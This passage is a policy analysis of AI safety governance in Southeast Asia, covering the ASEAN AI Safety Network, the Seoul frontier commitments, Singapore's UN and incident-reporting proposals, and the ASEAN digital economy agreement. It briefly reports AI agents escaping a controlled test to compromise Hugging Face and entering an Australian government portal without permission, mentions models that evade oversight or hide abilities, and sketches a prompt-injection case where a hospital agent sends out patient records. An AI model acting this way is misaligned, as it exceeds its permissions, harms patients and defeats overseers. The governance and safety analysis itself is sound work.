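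The digital economy agreement is the only major text touching on AI that is certain to be signed. The leaders' summary of it in May listed AI under "cooperation on emerging technologies", which suggests joint work more than duties for developers. The agreement is due to take effect 180 days after it is signed, according to *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026). That would be in mid-May 2027. Malaysia wants the network to help members cooperate on safe and secure AI under the agreement, so the agreement may eventually give the network more regular work.

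Malaysia continued to press for safeguards in Manila. Anwar argued that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops or how governments manage it (The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026)). His government also asked for more cooperation with China on rules and safeguards (The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026)). Anwar's position is hard to reconcile with a network that has no known arrangement for examining those corporations' models. Governments that rely on a developer's own test results let the developer decide much of what they know about its models.

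### Can Singapore give the network more to do?

Singapore took over as chair for 2027 at the end of the Manila summit. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, chose "deeper integration, wider partnerships" as the theme and spoke of a single ASEAN market (Xinhua, *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines*, 2026). Singapore's AI plans centre on helping more small firms adopt the technology and making it easier to move data across borders (Baharudin, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, 2026). These plans continue the Philippine project more than the Malaysian one.

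Singapore has been more ambitious outside ASEAN. In September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told a forum that countries could find common ground on evaluating AI and reporting incidents (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). A few days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution at the UN (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). These proposals are closer to the original purpose of a safety institute than anything ASEAN has published about its own network.

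Singapore could combine the two efforts by lending its institute's testers to the office in Kuala Lumpur. But it might prefer to work through its own institute and the UN, since the regional network is Malaysia's project and needs the agreement of ten other governments. Japan and Australia, which have offered ASEAN help with AI safety, would probably strengthen the network's training first, because that doesn't require any developer's permission.

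Computing power need not be a serious obstacle. In May the leaders welcomed ASEAN's first high-performance computer shared by all members. It runs at 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 quadrillion calculations a second. That is far less than the clusters that train frontier models, but testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one. The leaders presented the machine as a tool for general research and did not mention safety tests.

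### A localized text and an untested institution

The declaration meets most of the tests for whether a borrowed norm has been localized. Its drafters kept the name and several functions of the foreign model and attached them to the ASEAN Guide, the existing digital bodies and the habit of voluntary cooperation. The network could also raise its members' standing, which Acharya would call amplification. Gonzalez reports in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region* that the head of the Malaysian centre wanted it to give members a "better voice on the global stage".

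Whether ASEAN kept the core of the idea depends on what an AI safety institute is for. If it is meant to give governments an independent look at a model before public release, ASEAN kept only the name. But it may instead be meant to give governments their own knowledge of what AI can do and how it fails, which makes early access useful but not essential. This second reading is more reasonable for countries that import AI, and Singapore's work on languages supports it. Cambodia's government, for example, would still learn something new from testing a model in Khmer a week after its release. Both readings require someone to run tests, so a network that only trains officials and circulates reports would lack the core of the idea.

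It is too early to call the network decoupled, because its office may not have opened yet and has had little chance to change anyone's conduct. That reason should become less convincing during 2027. The first thing to look for is a published budget that names the funder, since an office that depends on successive foreign grants will tend to do what its donors want. The second is whether the office hires engineers as well as programme coordinators.

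Tests would be stronger evidence than either. ASEAN will have localized the institute in practice if the network publishes results for widely used models in several of the region's languages, and a ministry changes a purchase or a developer repairs a safeguard because of them. If by the end of 2027 the network has an office, a website and a calendar of workshops, but no results that anyone has acted on, decoupling will be the better description.

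## What do frontier safety commitments ask, and where do Southeast Asian states stand?

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. The commitments are still the main international statement of what frontier AI developers should do about severe risks. No Southeast Asian company was among the sixteen, and the commitments give the region's governments very little to do. Singapore has since made several proposals that would give countries without frontier developers a larger role.

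### What the companies promised at Seoul

Nine of the original signatories are American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs, which come down to six elements:

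| Element | What a company promises | What it can still decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | To assess severe risks before releasing a model, and before and during training | Whether assessment during training is "appropriate" |
| Thresholds | To define the point at which a risk would be intolerable, and to check how close each model is to it | Where the threshold lies |
| Mitigation | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or guarding it against theft | Which measures to use |
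| Stopping | Not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Whether its measures have failed |
| Accountability | To assign responsibility and enough resources inside the company | Who holds the responsibility |
| Transparency | To publish how it carries out the other promises | What is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish |

A company might, for example, set its threshold at the point where a model gives a chemistry student real help in making a nerve agent. If tests show that a new model is close to that point, the company adds safeguards and tests again. It has promised to shelve the model if no safeguard works well enough.

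That last promise makes the commitments more than a list of good practices, because a company might have to give up a product worth billions of dollars to keep it. It is also the hardest promise to check from outside, since the company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable.

The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. More organisations joined, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20, including the chipmaker NVIDIA. But the institute notes that speakers at the Paris summit talked more about AI's benefits than its risks, which made it doubtful whether governments would hold the companies to their promises.

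### The privileges of a home government

Under the Seoul commitments, the role of governments belongs mainly to "home governments", meaning those of the countries where companies have their headquarters. Companies should consider these governments' test results and, where appropriate, take their advice on thresholds. The thresholds should also fit the international agreements that the home government has joined. When a company withholds sensitive details from the public, it should still share them with "trusted actors". The only trusted actors named in the text are home governments and any body they appoint.

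OpenAI's home government is that of the United States. Indonesia has far more people using American models than most countries do, but under the commitments it has the same standing as any other outside government. It can read what OpenAI publishes, and OpenAI should explain how, "if at all", it involves outside governments in assessing risks.

The wording does leave some openings. A company may treat any government as a trusted actor, and a home government may name other bodies whose tests the company should consider. The American government could name Singapore's AI safety institute. Singapore has also approached companies directly. In June 2026 its media and technology regulator, IMDA, announced a partnership with Microsoft on AI safety, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026). Few other governments in the region have enough staff to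 make such a partnership worthwhile for a company.

### Which promises became law

The European Union and California have turned parts of the Seoul commitments into official rules.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models. Its safety chapter covers all six of the Seoul elements, including the promise to go ahead only if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. It also has companies report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Most of the large American developers signed, but Meta, which had made the Seoul commitments, refused.

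California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or do more than US$1 billion in damage. Each developer decides what goes into its framework, and the state does not forbid any model, but a developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to US$1 million. A voluntary commitment made in Seoul can therefore become enforceable in California once a company writes it into its framework.

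Officials in Indonesia or Vietnam can read the frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53, but not the incident reports, which go to the state's emergency services office. They therefore get some of the benefit of a law they had no part in making.

### The promise to stop has weakened

Companies have been backing away from promises to pause development when their safeguards fall short. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to do so unilaterally, arguing that the world might end up less safe if one careful developer paused while others continued. The argument has some force, but it applies equally to every competing company, and if all of them accepted it, none would pause.

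Anthropic's change does not clearly break the Seoul commitments. They let a company change its approach if it publishes its reasons, as Anthropic did. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, a company that justifies its conduct still recognises the norm. But a norm offers little protection to anyone relying on it if companies may revise it whenever it becomes a burden.

The White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments that American companies made with President Trump, adds outside checks but no known duty to stop. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Seoul text had relied on companies to supervise themselves, so the accord strengthens accountability,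 though how much depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

France gathered nine governments and nine companies in Paris on 9 November 2026 to sign the Paris Call. In the text, published by Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral promised to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training. This differs from what companies promised at Seoul because it does not specify when a developer would shut a model down.

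The Paris signatories also promised to publish evaluation findings in a standard format and keep them in a shared public repository. This would help a ministry that has no testers of its own. Google, Meta and Amazon did not sign, nor did the US government or any Chinese company. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

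No Southeast Asian government or company signed the Paris Call.

### Which summit texts the region endorsed

Governments have made their own statements at the AI summits. Southeast Asian support for these has been patchy, and only Singapore has endorsed all of them:

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul leaders, May 2024 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
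|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Philippines | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cambodia | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thailand | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Myanmar | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Brunei, Laos, Malaysia, Timor-Leste, Vietnam | No | No | No | No | No |

The Bletchley column follows the list of signatories published by Computer Weekly. An early list of Paris summit signatories in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) omits Cambodia, but the UN's office there confirmed that Cambodia had signed (UN Cambodia's *Workshop on "Prepare Cambodia for Artificial Intelligence"*).

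A "no" in the Bletchley or Seoul column may mean only that a government did not attend, since both meetings were small. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists only ten countries and the EU as joining the leaders' declaration at Seoul. New Delhi was much more open, with 90 countries on its final list, so the absence of Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam is a little more surprising, though none of them is known to have objected to the text.

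The ministers' statement at Seoul is the most demanding of the five. According to a British government press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Their two examples were a model that meaningfully helps people outside government make or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The governments hoped to discuss proposals at the Paris summit.

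Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore therefore accepted the idea of a risk threshold eight months before ASEAN's Expanded Guide left frontier risks for later. This is evidence against the view that the region objects to the idea itself. However, the promise was easy to make because the three governments were agreeing to work on thresholds for other countries' companies.

The February 2025 Paris statement commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "notes" the voluntary commitments launched there, but it sets no threshold and does not assign anyone to write one. The New Delhi declaration, issued a year later, does not contain the word "safety" (Indian Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and takes up a collection of shared tools and benchmarks that anyone may use. The declaration also promises to respect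 national sovereignty, and most of its other initiatives are explicitly voluntary.

The number of Southeast Asian endorsements rose from three at Bletchley to five at New Delhi, while the texts moved away from frontier risk. The increase is better explained by what the later summits offered than by growing support for AI safety. They offered cheap computing, skills and access, which governments in the region had wanted all along.

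Endorsements are also a poor guide to what a government does at home. Myanmar endorsed the New Delhi text during a civil war. Malaysia and Vietnam endorsed none of the five texts, but Malaysia led the creation of ASEAN AI SAFE and Vietnam has the region's only comprehensive AI law.

### Regional developers and frontier promises

No Southeast Asian developer appears to have made frontier safety commitments. The simplest reason is that the commitments cover only frontier models, and neither Singapore's SEA-LION nor Vietnam's PhoGPT comes close to being one.

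Frontier safety is still relevant to regional developers. Recent versions of SEA-LION build on open models from larger foreign companies. A team that retrains such a model in Khmer or Burmese can accidentally weaken the original safeguards, and others can deliberately remove them. The Paris Call's developers acknowledged the problem of deliberate removal, which they call "abliteration", and said they wanted to address it without losing the benefits of open models. A promise to retest a model after adapting it would suit a small laboratory in Singapore or Hanoi better than a promise to set thresholds for catastrophic risk. None of the frontier texts has a version for such laboratories.

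### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's first attempt to influence the frontier safety debate focused on research. In April 2025 it brought together more than a hundred AI researchers and officials, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and academics from leading American and Chinese universities. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, came out the following month.

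The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities sorts the open problems into three groups. Risk assessment covers how to measure what a model can do and how much harm it might cause. Development covers how to build systems that do what their designers intend. Control covers how to manage a system once it is running, including how to monitor it and ensure that people can still switch it off. Together, these are meant to provide several layers of defence, so that a failure in one need not lead to disaster.

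The organisers looked for research that rivals would want to share. A company may keep its training methods secret and still gain if a competitor publishes a better way to detect a model that is hiding its abilities. The same holds for the United States and China, since neither would benefit from an accident in the other's laboratory.

The document is not binding. Contributors took part as experts, and no government had to change its policies. It may still have had some influence, because the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to take account of new science on risk assessment. It also had diplomatic value, because it showed that people from American and Chinese institutions would put their names to the same safety text if a third country hosted them. Singapore has played that role in other fields for decades.

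### A call for control, and for a convention

Singapore became more ambitious in September 2026, after alarming incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had broken out of a controlled test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lee reported that another OpenAI agent had entered the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal without permission. Australia, like Indonesia, is not OpenAI's home government, so the Seoul commitments gave it no special claim to an explanation.

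On 21 September, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong joined leaders from 19 other countries and the European Commission in signing a text that Norway and Finland had initiated. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) includes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators.
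- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The request for mandatory testing goes beyond anything in Singapore's AI frameworks. The text does not specify who would make the testing mandatory, so Singapore could sign it without committing to pass a law.

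Five days later its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, took the third request further in a speech to the UN General Assembly. He asked countries to "explore all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes a framework convention as a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions. The UN's 1992 climate convention is the best-known example. Countries join the general treaty first and negotiate the more demanding obligations later, which is similar to how ASEAN works.

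Balakrishnan named three dangers: loss of control over autonomous systems, misuse by people seeking biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and wide political and economic disruption. The first two are frontier risks in the narrow sense. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause because the United States and China were both speeding up, and he wanted institutions that could set safeguards instead.

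Singapore did not choose between his two models for a new institution, which are very different. The International Telecommunication Union coordinates technical standards and radio frequencies and has no inspectors, while the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Most governments would easily accept an AI body modelled on the telecommunication union, but it could not check whether developers kept their promises. A body modelled on the atomic energy agency could, but it would need the consent of the countries where frontier developers work, and at the time the United States and China had only begun to arrange a dialogue on AI safety.

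The main objection to an AI convention is that it would take too long. Countries adopted the climate convention in 1992 and took another 23 years to reach the Paris Agreement. An AI treaty on that timetable would arrive many generations of models too late. Supporters could reply that a convention need not delay smaller, faster agreements, one of which Singapore has proposed.

### The incident-reporting pilot

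Wong made that proposal on 28 October 2026, at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. He suggested that interested countries start a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. His digital minister, Josephine Teo, had compared AI safety with civil aviation the month before (Lee (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

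The pilot would work in stages, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Participants would agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. They would see what worked before considering anything larger. Wong also wanted small groups of interested countries from different regions to lead the work, building on existing efforts.

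He argued for the pilot on the grounds that most knowledge of how safe frontier models are comes from the companies that build them, while businesses and governments around the world use the models and run into failures of their own. For example, an AI agent in a Singaporean hospital might delete a set of patient records, which a technician restores from a backup an hour later. Nobody is hurt, so the event may not trigger any existing duty to report it, even though a hospital in Nairobi that uses the same agent would want to know about it.

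This fills a gap in the Seoul commitments, where companies promised only to "work toward information sharing" and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. It also lets countries without frontier developers contribute, since they can record what a released model did without having access to unreleased ones.

The comparison with aviation has limits. An airline has to report an accident, and investigators can examine the wreckage. Wong's pilot scheme would put no duty on developers, who hold the logs that often explain why a model misbehaved, so a group of governments might collect hundreds of reports without learning the cause. Governments may also not report embarrassing incidents, particularly those involving police or army systems.

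Part of the idea has support outside the region. Twelve days after Wong spoke, the signatories of the Paris Call agreed that aligning how they classify incidents and sharing information on serious ones would be valuable. They also agreed to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". Singapore did not sign, but neither did 14 of the other 19 countries that had signed the September call, so its absence probably does not mean it disagreed.

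These proposals look more like norm subsidiarity than localization, because a small state is suggesting rules for more powerful ones instead of adapting theirs. Singapore's motives are partly commercial. It plans to profit from using models that others build, so it has good reason to want them to be reliable. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state who spoke about common safeguards in September, said in the same speech that Singapore should become "exceptionally good" at turning AI into economic and social value.

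Tan also went further than his colleagues on thresholds. He wanted countries to agree on when extra safeguards should begin, such as when an evaluation shows that a model has crossed an important capability level. The safeguards might restrict what the model can access, log what it does or let an operator step in. But he did not want every country to regulate AI the same way.

### Do other ASEAN members agree?

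Singapore's neighbours have shown little sign so far of taking up its proposals. When Finland published the September call, Singapore was the only ASEAN member to have signed it. The call stayed open for signature, and AsiaOne counted 22 countries by late October, two more than the original list, so another ASEAN member may have joined since. No other ASEAN government appears to have publicly backed the UN convention or offered to join the reporting pilot. The best-known call similar to Balakrishnan's came from Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

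The neighbours have not publicly rejected the proposals either, and some of their statements are compatible with them. Malaysia wants stronger safeguards and objects to technology corporations setting the terms. ASEAN's secretary-general has said that AI must not surpass or replace humans, which is close to Wong's statement that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", quoted in AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). But almost any government could agree with these two statements, since neither includes specific requirements for developers.

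Singapore has not needed its neighbours' agreement so far. It made its case at the UN and in a group led by two Nordic countries, and its plan for small groups of willing states would let the reporting pilot start without ASEAN's consensus. This approach is faster and avoids having ten other governments edit the proposal, but it has also given them no formal occasion to say what they think of it.

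## Which frontier commitments is the region likely to adopt?

ASEAN will probably adopt voluntary incident reporting and some testing of models already on the market, but not a duty to stop developing a dangerous model. This forecast is based on the human rights and cyber cases, in which members adopted what helped them protect themselves and avoided anything that let others judge them. However, frontier commitments bind foreign companies rather than ASEAN's governments, so the older cases may be a poor guide in some respects.

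### Six commitments, rated

The table rates six commitments on Acharya's four conditions. The condition of "felt need" is met when people notice a gap in the existing rules but the rest of the system still works. The other three are credible local advocates, an older local norm to build on, and a gain in standing. The table also rates how much each commitment would limit members' sovereignty, because this factor best explained what they did with the cyber norms.

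"Transparency to deployers" means telling the banks, hospitals and ministries that use a model what its developer has tested. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, so a thief who copies them has the model.

The ratings are inferences from the earlier cases. Nobody has tested them, and several could reasonably move up or down a step.

| Commitment | Felt need | Insider proponents | Local norm to build on | Gain in standing | Cost to sovereignty | Likely result |
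|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Medium, rising | Strong (Singapore) | Strong (sharing of cyber incidents) | High | Low if voluntary | Voluntary, confidential sharing |
| Model testing | Medium | Strong (Singapore) | Medium (language benchmarks) | High | Low | Tests of released models only |
| Transparency to deployers | Medium | Medium (bank supervisors) | Strong (disclosure in the ASEAN Guide) | Low | Low | Guidance for buyers |
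| Security of model weights | Low | Weak | Medium (protection of critical infrastructure) | Low | Medium | Left to companies and host countries |
| Risk thresholds | Low | Weak outside Singapore | Weak | Medium | Low now, higher if the region builds such models | General wording with no duty |
| Halting development | Low | None | None in use | Low | Low now, higher if the region builds such models | Left out |

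Testing is a good candidate for adoption because a government can learn something useful by trying a released model in a language such as Burmese, and it does not need the developer's consent to do so. Testing before release would require an agreement with each company, and Singapore is the only ASEAN member well placed to get one.

Whether the region will adopt thresholds is harder to predict. Three members have agreed to work on shared ones, but a threshold matters only if something has to happen when a model reaches it, and only Singapore has said much about what that would be.

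### Incident reporting in full

Suppose a hospital in Cebu uses an AI agent to manage appointments. Someone emails the hospital hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and sends out patients' records. The hospital tells the Philippine computer emergency response team, which today would probably treat it as an ordinary data breach. Under a regional scheme for reporting AI incidents, the team would also record which model the agent used, what it had permission to do and how the failure began. The team would then remove the names and send the report to its counterparts in other countries. A hospital in Penang with the same agent could then cut off the agent's access to email.

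Cyber cooperation leaves a gap because response teams look for intruders, and many AI failures involve none, such as when an agent misreads a request and deletes a folder. When Grok produced sexualised images, three governments each worked out a response alone. Yet cyber cooperation works well enough that nobody wants to replace it. Acharya's theory requires both a gap in the existing arrangement and a wish to keep it.

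Singapore's prime minister is a strong advocate within the region, and his country has already paid for the regional response team. But neighbouring countries may see an AI scheme as Singapore's project, and Malaysia, which expects to host ASEAN AI SAFE, could feel bypassed. Singapore and Malaysia shared the work on the cyber norms, and a similar arrangement would help with AI.

ASEAN has already drawn an unusually clear link between AI incident reporting and an older norm in cybersecurity. In January 2025, the Expanded Guide proposed that members agree on what counts as an AI incident, using terms from cybersecurity. The regional response team's system for exchanging reports could include AI incidents if a few fields were added to the form. ASEAN would also gain standing, as it did in 2018 when it became the first regional organisation to subscribe to the cyber norms.

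Judging by the same record, governments would probably narrow the scheme. Each would decide what to send, the reports would stay confidential, and police and military systems would be excluded. The hospitals in Cebu and Penang would still benefit, but not a victim of a faulty police system or researchers who wanted to count failures.

Participants would also have no power to make a developer explain what went wrong. Such a scheme could warn users quickly but might rarely find the cause.

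### Halting at a threshold in full

Southeast Asian governments feel little need for the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds. The region has no frontier developer, and in 2025 ASEAN regarded AI that escapes human control as beyond current technology.

Nobody in the region is promoting it either. Singapore's foreign minister came closest to the subject at the UN in September 2026, when he said it was too late to ask for a pause.

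Two local practices seem to offer only limited support for a duty to halt. The ASEAN Guide advises that an unsafe system should be able to shut itself down, but this applies to a single system in use, such as a hospital's, not to whether a company should train its next model. The governments that blocked Grok stopped a service only after it had harmed people.

The third practice is the most promising. In 1995 ten Southeast Asian countries, all of ASEAN's present members except Timor-Leste, signed a treaty that made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The treaty bars them from ever developing or acquiring nuclear weapons, although none of them was building any. The region therefore has a precedent for a binding promise to forgo a dangerous technology.

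But the treaty also shows how hard it is to bind outside powers. Its protocol asks the five recognised nuclear powers to respect the zone, and none of them signed it for more than 25 years after the treaty took effect. ASEAN could bind only its own members, whose conduct was not the problem. No government appears to have connected the treaty with frontier AI, so it does not count as a graft, but it is probably the best starting point for a local politician who wants to argue for halting.

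ASEAN is more likely to turn the Seoul commitment to halt into a power to suspend a service after a serious incident. Vietnam's AI law already provides for this, and other members can do it under older laws, as they did when they blocked Grok. A regional text could describe such a power as a safeguard against losing control of AI. But the power would still lack the core of the Seoul commitment, which is to stop before anyone is hurt.

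### Where the older cases may mislead

Frontier commitments apply mostly to companies in California and China, so ASEAN has much less reason to resist them on sovereignty grounds than it had to resist human rights and cyber norms, which applied to governments. ASEAN's leaders could endorse every Seoul commitment without changing any domestic practice, and the companies could carry on as before.

The forecast is therefore less reliable for what ASEAN agrees to on paper than for what its members do. ASEAN may well accept stronger wording than the table suggests, particularly if a partner asks for it. Clauses that call on members to act, such as by reporting a failure in a ministry's own system or paying people to run tests, are more informative.

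ASEAN's slow pace is another problem. Its checklist for the cyber norms came out almost ten years after the norms. At that pace, a checklist for the Seoul commitments would appear around the end of 2033. The 2024 Guide covered AI that classifies and predicts, and within two years Singapore was writing guidance on AI agents. Slow negotiation favours general procedures, such as a reporting channel, over detailed rules about particular capabilities.

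The cyber norms also had fixed wording by the time ASEAN adopted them, whereas the frontier norm is still changing. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and companies have since signed new sets of promises in Washington and Paris. If developers abandon the duty to halt, readers will be able to infer little about ASEAN from its absence in an ASEAN text. An unsettled norm can also be easier to influence, which may be one reason Singapore has been so active.

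A serious AI incident could speed up adoption, since Acharya lists crises among the things that make people look for new norms. But ASEAN did not quickly build a strong new institution after either the 1997 financial crisis or the pandemic.

National governments react faster than the regional bloc. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks of the first reports, without waiting for ASEAN. After a disaster involving an AI model, we expect several governments to block the model and issue emergency rules within days, and a regional statement to follow some weeks later. Governments in the region might then impose a common duty on developers if the same model had harmed people in several countries at once.

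### What governments could ask of developers

A ministry can influence AI developers through what it buys, without a new law or anyone else's consent. Before signing a contract, it can ask for the developer's test results in the local language, prompt notice of serious failures, and a chance to retest after each major update.

Indonesia already does something similar with other software. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025), a brief from a regional research institute in Jakarta, describes a 2019 regulation that requires suppliers of customised software for public bodies to hand over the source code or leave it with a third party. The government can then maintain the system if the supplier disappears.

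The regulation would not cover an ordinary subscription to an American chatbot, which most ministries get under the company's standard contract. A single buyer in Laos is unlikely to get that contract changed. Shared contract terms would help, because a company that refuses Laos might not refuse eleven governments making the same request. Singapore plans to invest in "governance toolkits" for the region, according to Baharudin. A model contract would be a sensible addition to them.

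Loss of market access is a stronger threat, as the Grok blocks suggested. But a block also hurts the people and firms that use the service, and a government that depends on exports to the United States has to take American complaints about its AI rules seriously.

Data centres give the region a different kind of influence. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, expects the region's capacity to triple between 2025 and 2030, Baharudin reports. A company that runs a frontier model from a data centre in Johor has to keep a copy of the weights there. Malaysia could require operators to limit who can copy the weights, keep records of access and report any theft. It could add these duties to its existing rules for protecting critical infrastructure.

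Malaysia would have less bargaining power before construction, when a company can still choose Thailand or Indonesia. Once the company has spent billions on a site, moving becomes expensive, but a government that adds heavy conditions then may lose the next investment. Malaysia also could not stop a company from training a dangerous model elsewhere, such as in Texas.

Model weight security could still advance faster than its low ratings suggest. The United States already restricts who may use advanced American chips in the region. Malaysia might adopt strict security rules to reassure American officials and keep its access to those chips. Self-interest under outside pressure would explain such a move better than localization would.

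### What the digital economy agreement adds

The binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement, due to take effect on 13 May 2027, could in principle turn voluntary AI norms into duties.

It is unclear what ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) requires on AI. Singapore's trade ministry had said that the text would come out at the signing, but it was not available the next day, according to the Taiwanese report *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (報新聞, 2026). Campaigners had been asking for the text since at least September (Liang, 2026, *Civil society groups question ASEAN’s digital economy pact*).

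Evidence from before the signing suggests that the agreement's AI clause is weak. In June 2024 ASEAN's science ministers listed AI among the subjects "to be discussed under the emerging topics provision" (ASEAN (2024)). EngageMedia's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026), a digital rights group's guide, describes an AI chapter that encourages members to align with the ASEAN Guide and sets regional benchmarks for fairness, transparency and safety. If the final text matches this account, the clause will be too vague to require any developer to test a model, even though the treaty is binding.

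Another clause could affect AI oversight more. It forbids governments to force companies to disclose source code, according to journalist Lisa Wong's report from Manila, *【現場直擊】東協數位經濟協定馬尼拉拍板 力拚2兆美元規模 台灣恐邊緣化* (2026). Its effect depends largely on the exceptions. In their advice to the negotiators, Mahusin and Prilliadi distinguished disclosure from access, in which an inspector examines code under controlled conditions without publishing it. They recommended giving regulators access both before a high-risk system goes on sale and during later investigations. Singapore's digital trade agreement with the EU allows access at both stages. An older Pacific trade pact, the CPTPP, lets governments require changes to code but does not clearly guarantee that they can see it.

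Most safety tests could continue even under a strict ban, because testers send questions to a model and study its answers. Weights are not instructions that a person can read, so a narrow clause might not cover them. After an accident, however, an investigator might need a safeguard's code to find out why it failed, and the developer could refuse to provide it if the ban covered algorithms and had no exception for investigations. FMA's *ASEAN civil society urges transparency and public engagement* shows that campaigners saw this problem during the talks and wanted governments to keep the power to audit code and algorithms in sectors such as finance and energy.

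The most useful feature of ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement for AI safety may be that members that are ready can start a project and let others join later. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, said this would keep ASEAN from moving at the pace of its slowest member (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). If the text allows such AI projects, Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines might begin exchanging AI incident reports while Laos and Myanmar stayed out. Gan's examples of early projects were digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents.

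Some members might not be ready by May. VCCI's *How ASEAN is testing the concept of digital multilateralism* (2026), a reposted World Economic Forum article, says each member must write the commitments into national law. Thailand was still preparing to ratify the agreement the day after the signing, according to Post Today's *ศุภจีชูบทบาทไทยดันอาเซียนลงนาม DEFA จ่อมีผลกลางปี 2570* (2026), and a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld in March that her country would also need to ratify it.

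Lisa Wong reports that David Weller, a policy director at Google, suggested in Manila that ASEAN expand the digital agreement into an AI framework agreement based on international standards. Google may prefer one set of regional rules to eleven national ones. Its support also suggests that it doesn't expect ASEAN's rules to be very demanding.

### What the public thinks

Southeast Asians are more optimistic about AI than people in most rich countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 80 percent of Indonesians and 77 percent of Thais said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Weller, who has an interest in the subject, told the Manila audience that optimism in ASEAN was 1.6 times as high as elsewhere. Ipsos surveys people online, so its respondents in poorer countries tend to be richer and more urban than the general population.

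The World Risk Poll, a 2021 survey of 125,000 people in 121 countries, covers more of the population. *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (2025), a Cambridge policy brief, uses it to compare public worries about AI, data security and privacy with what ASEAN's governments regulate, and argues that rules need to match citizens' concerns if people are to trust them. But the interviews took place before ChatGPT existed, so they cannot show what anyone thinks about frontier models.

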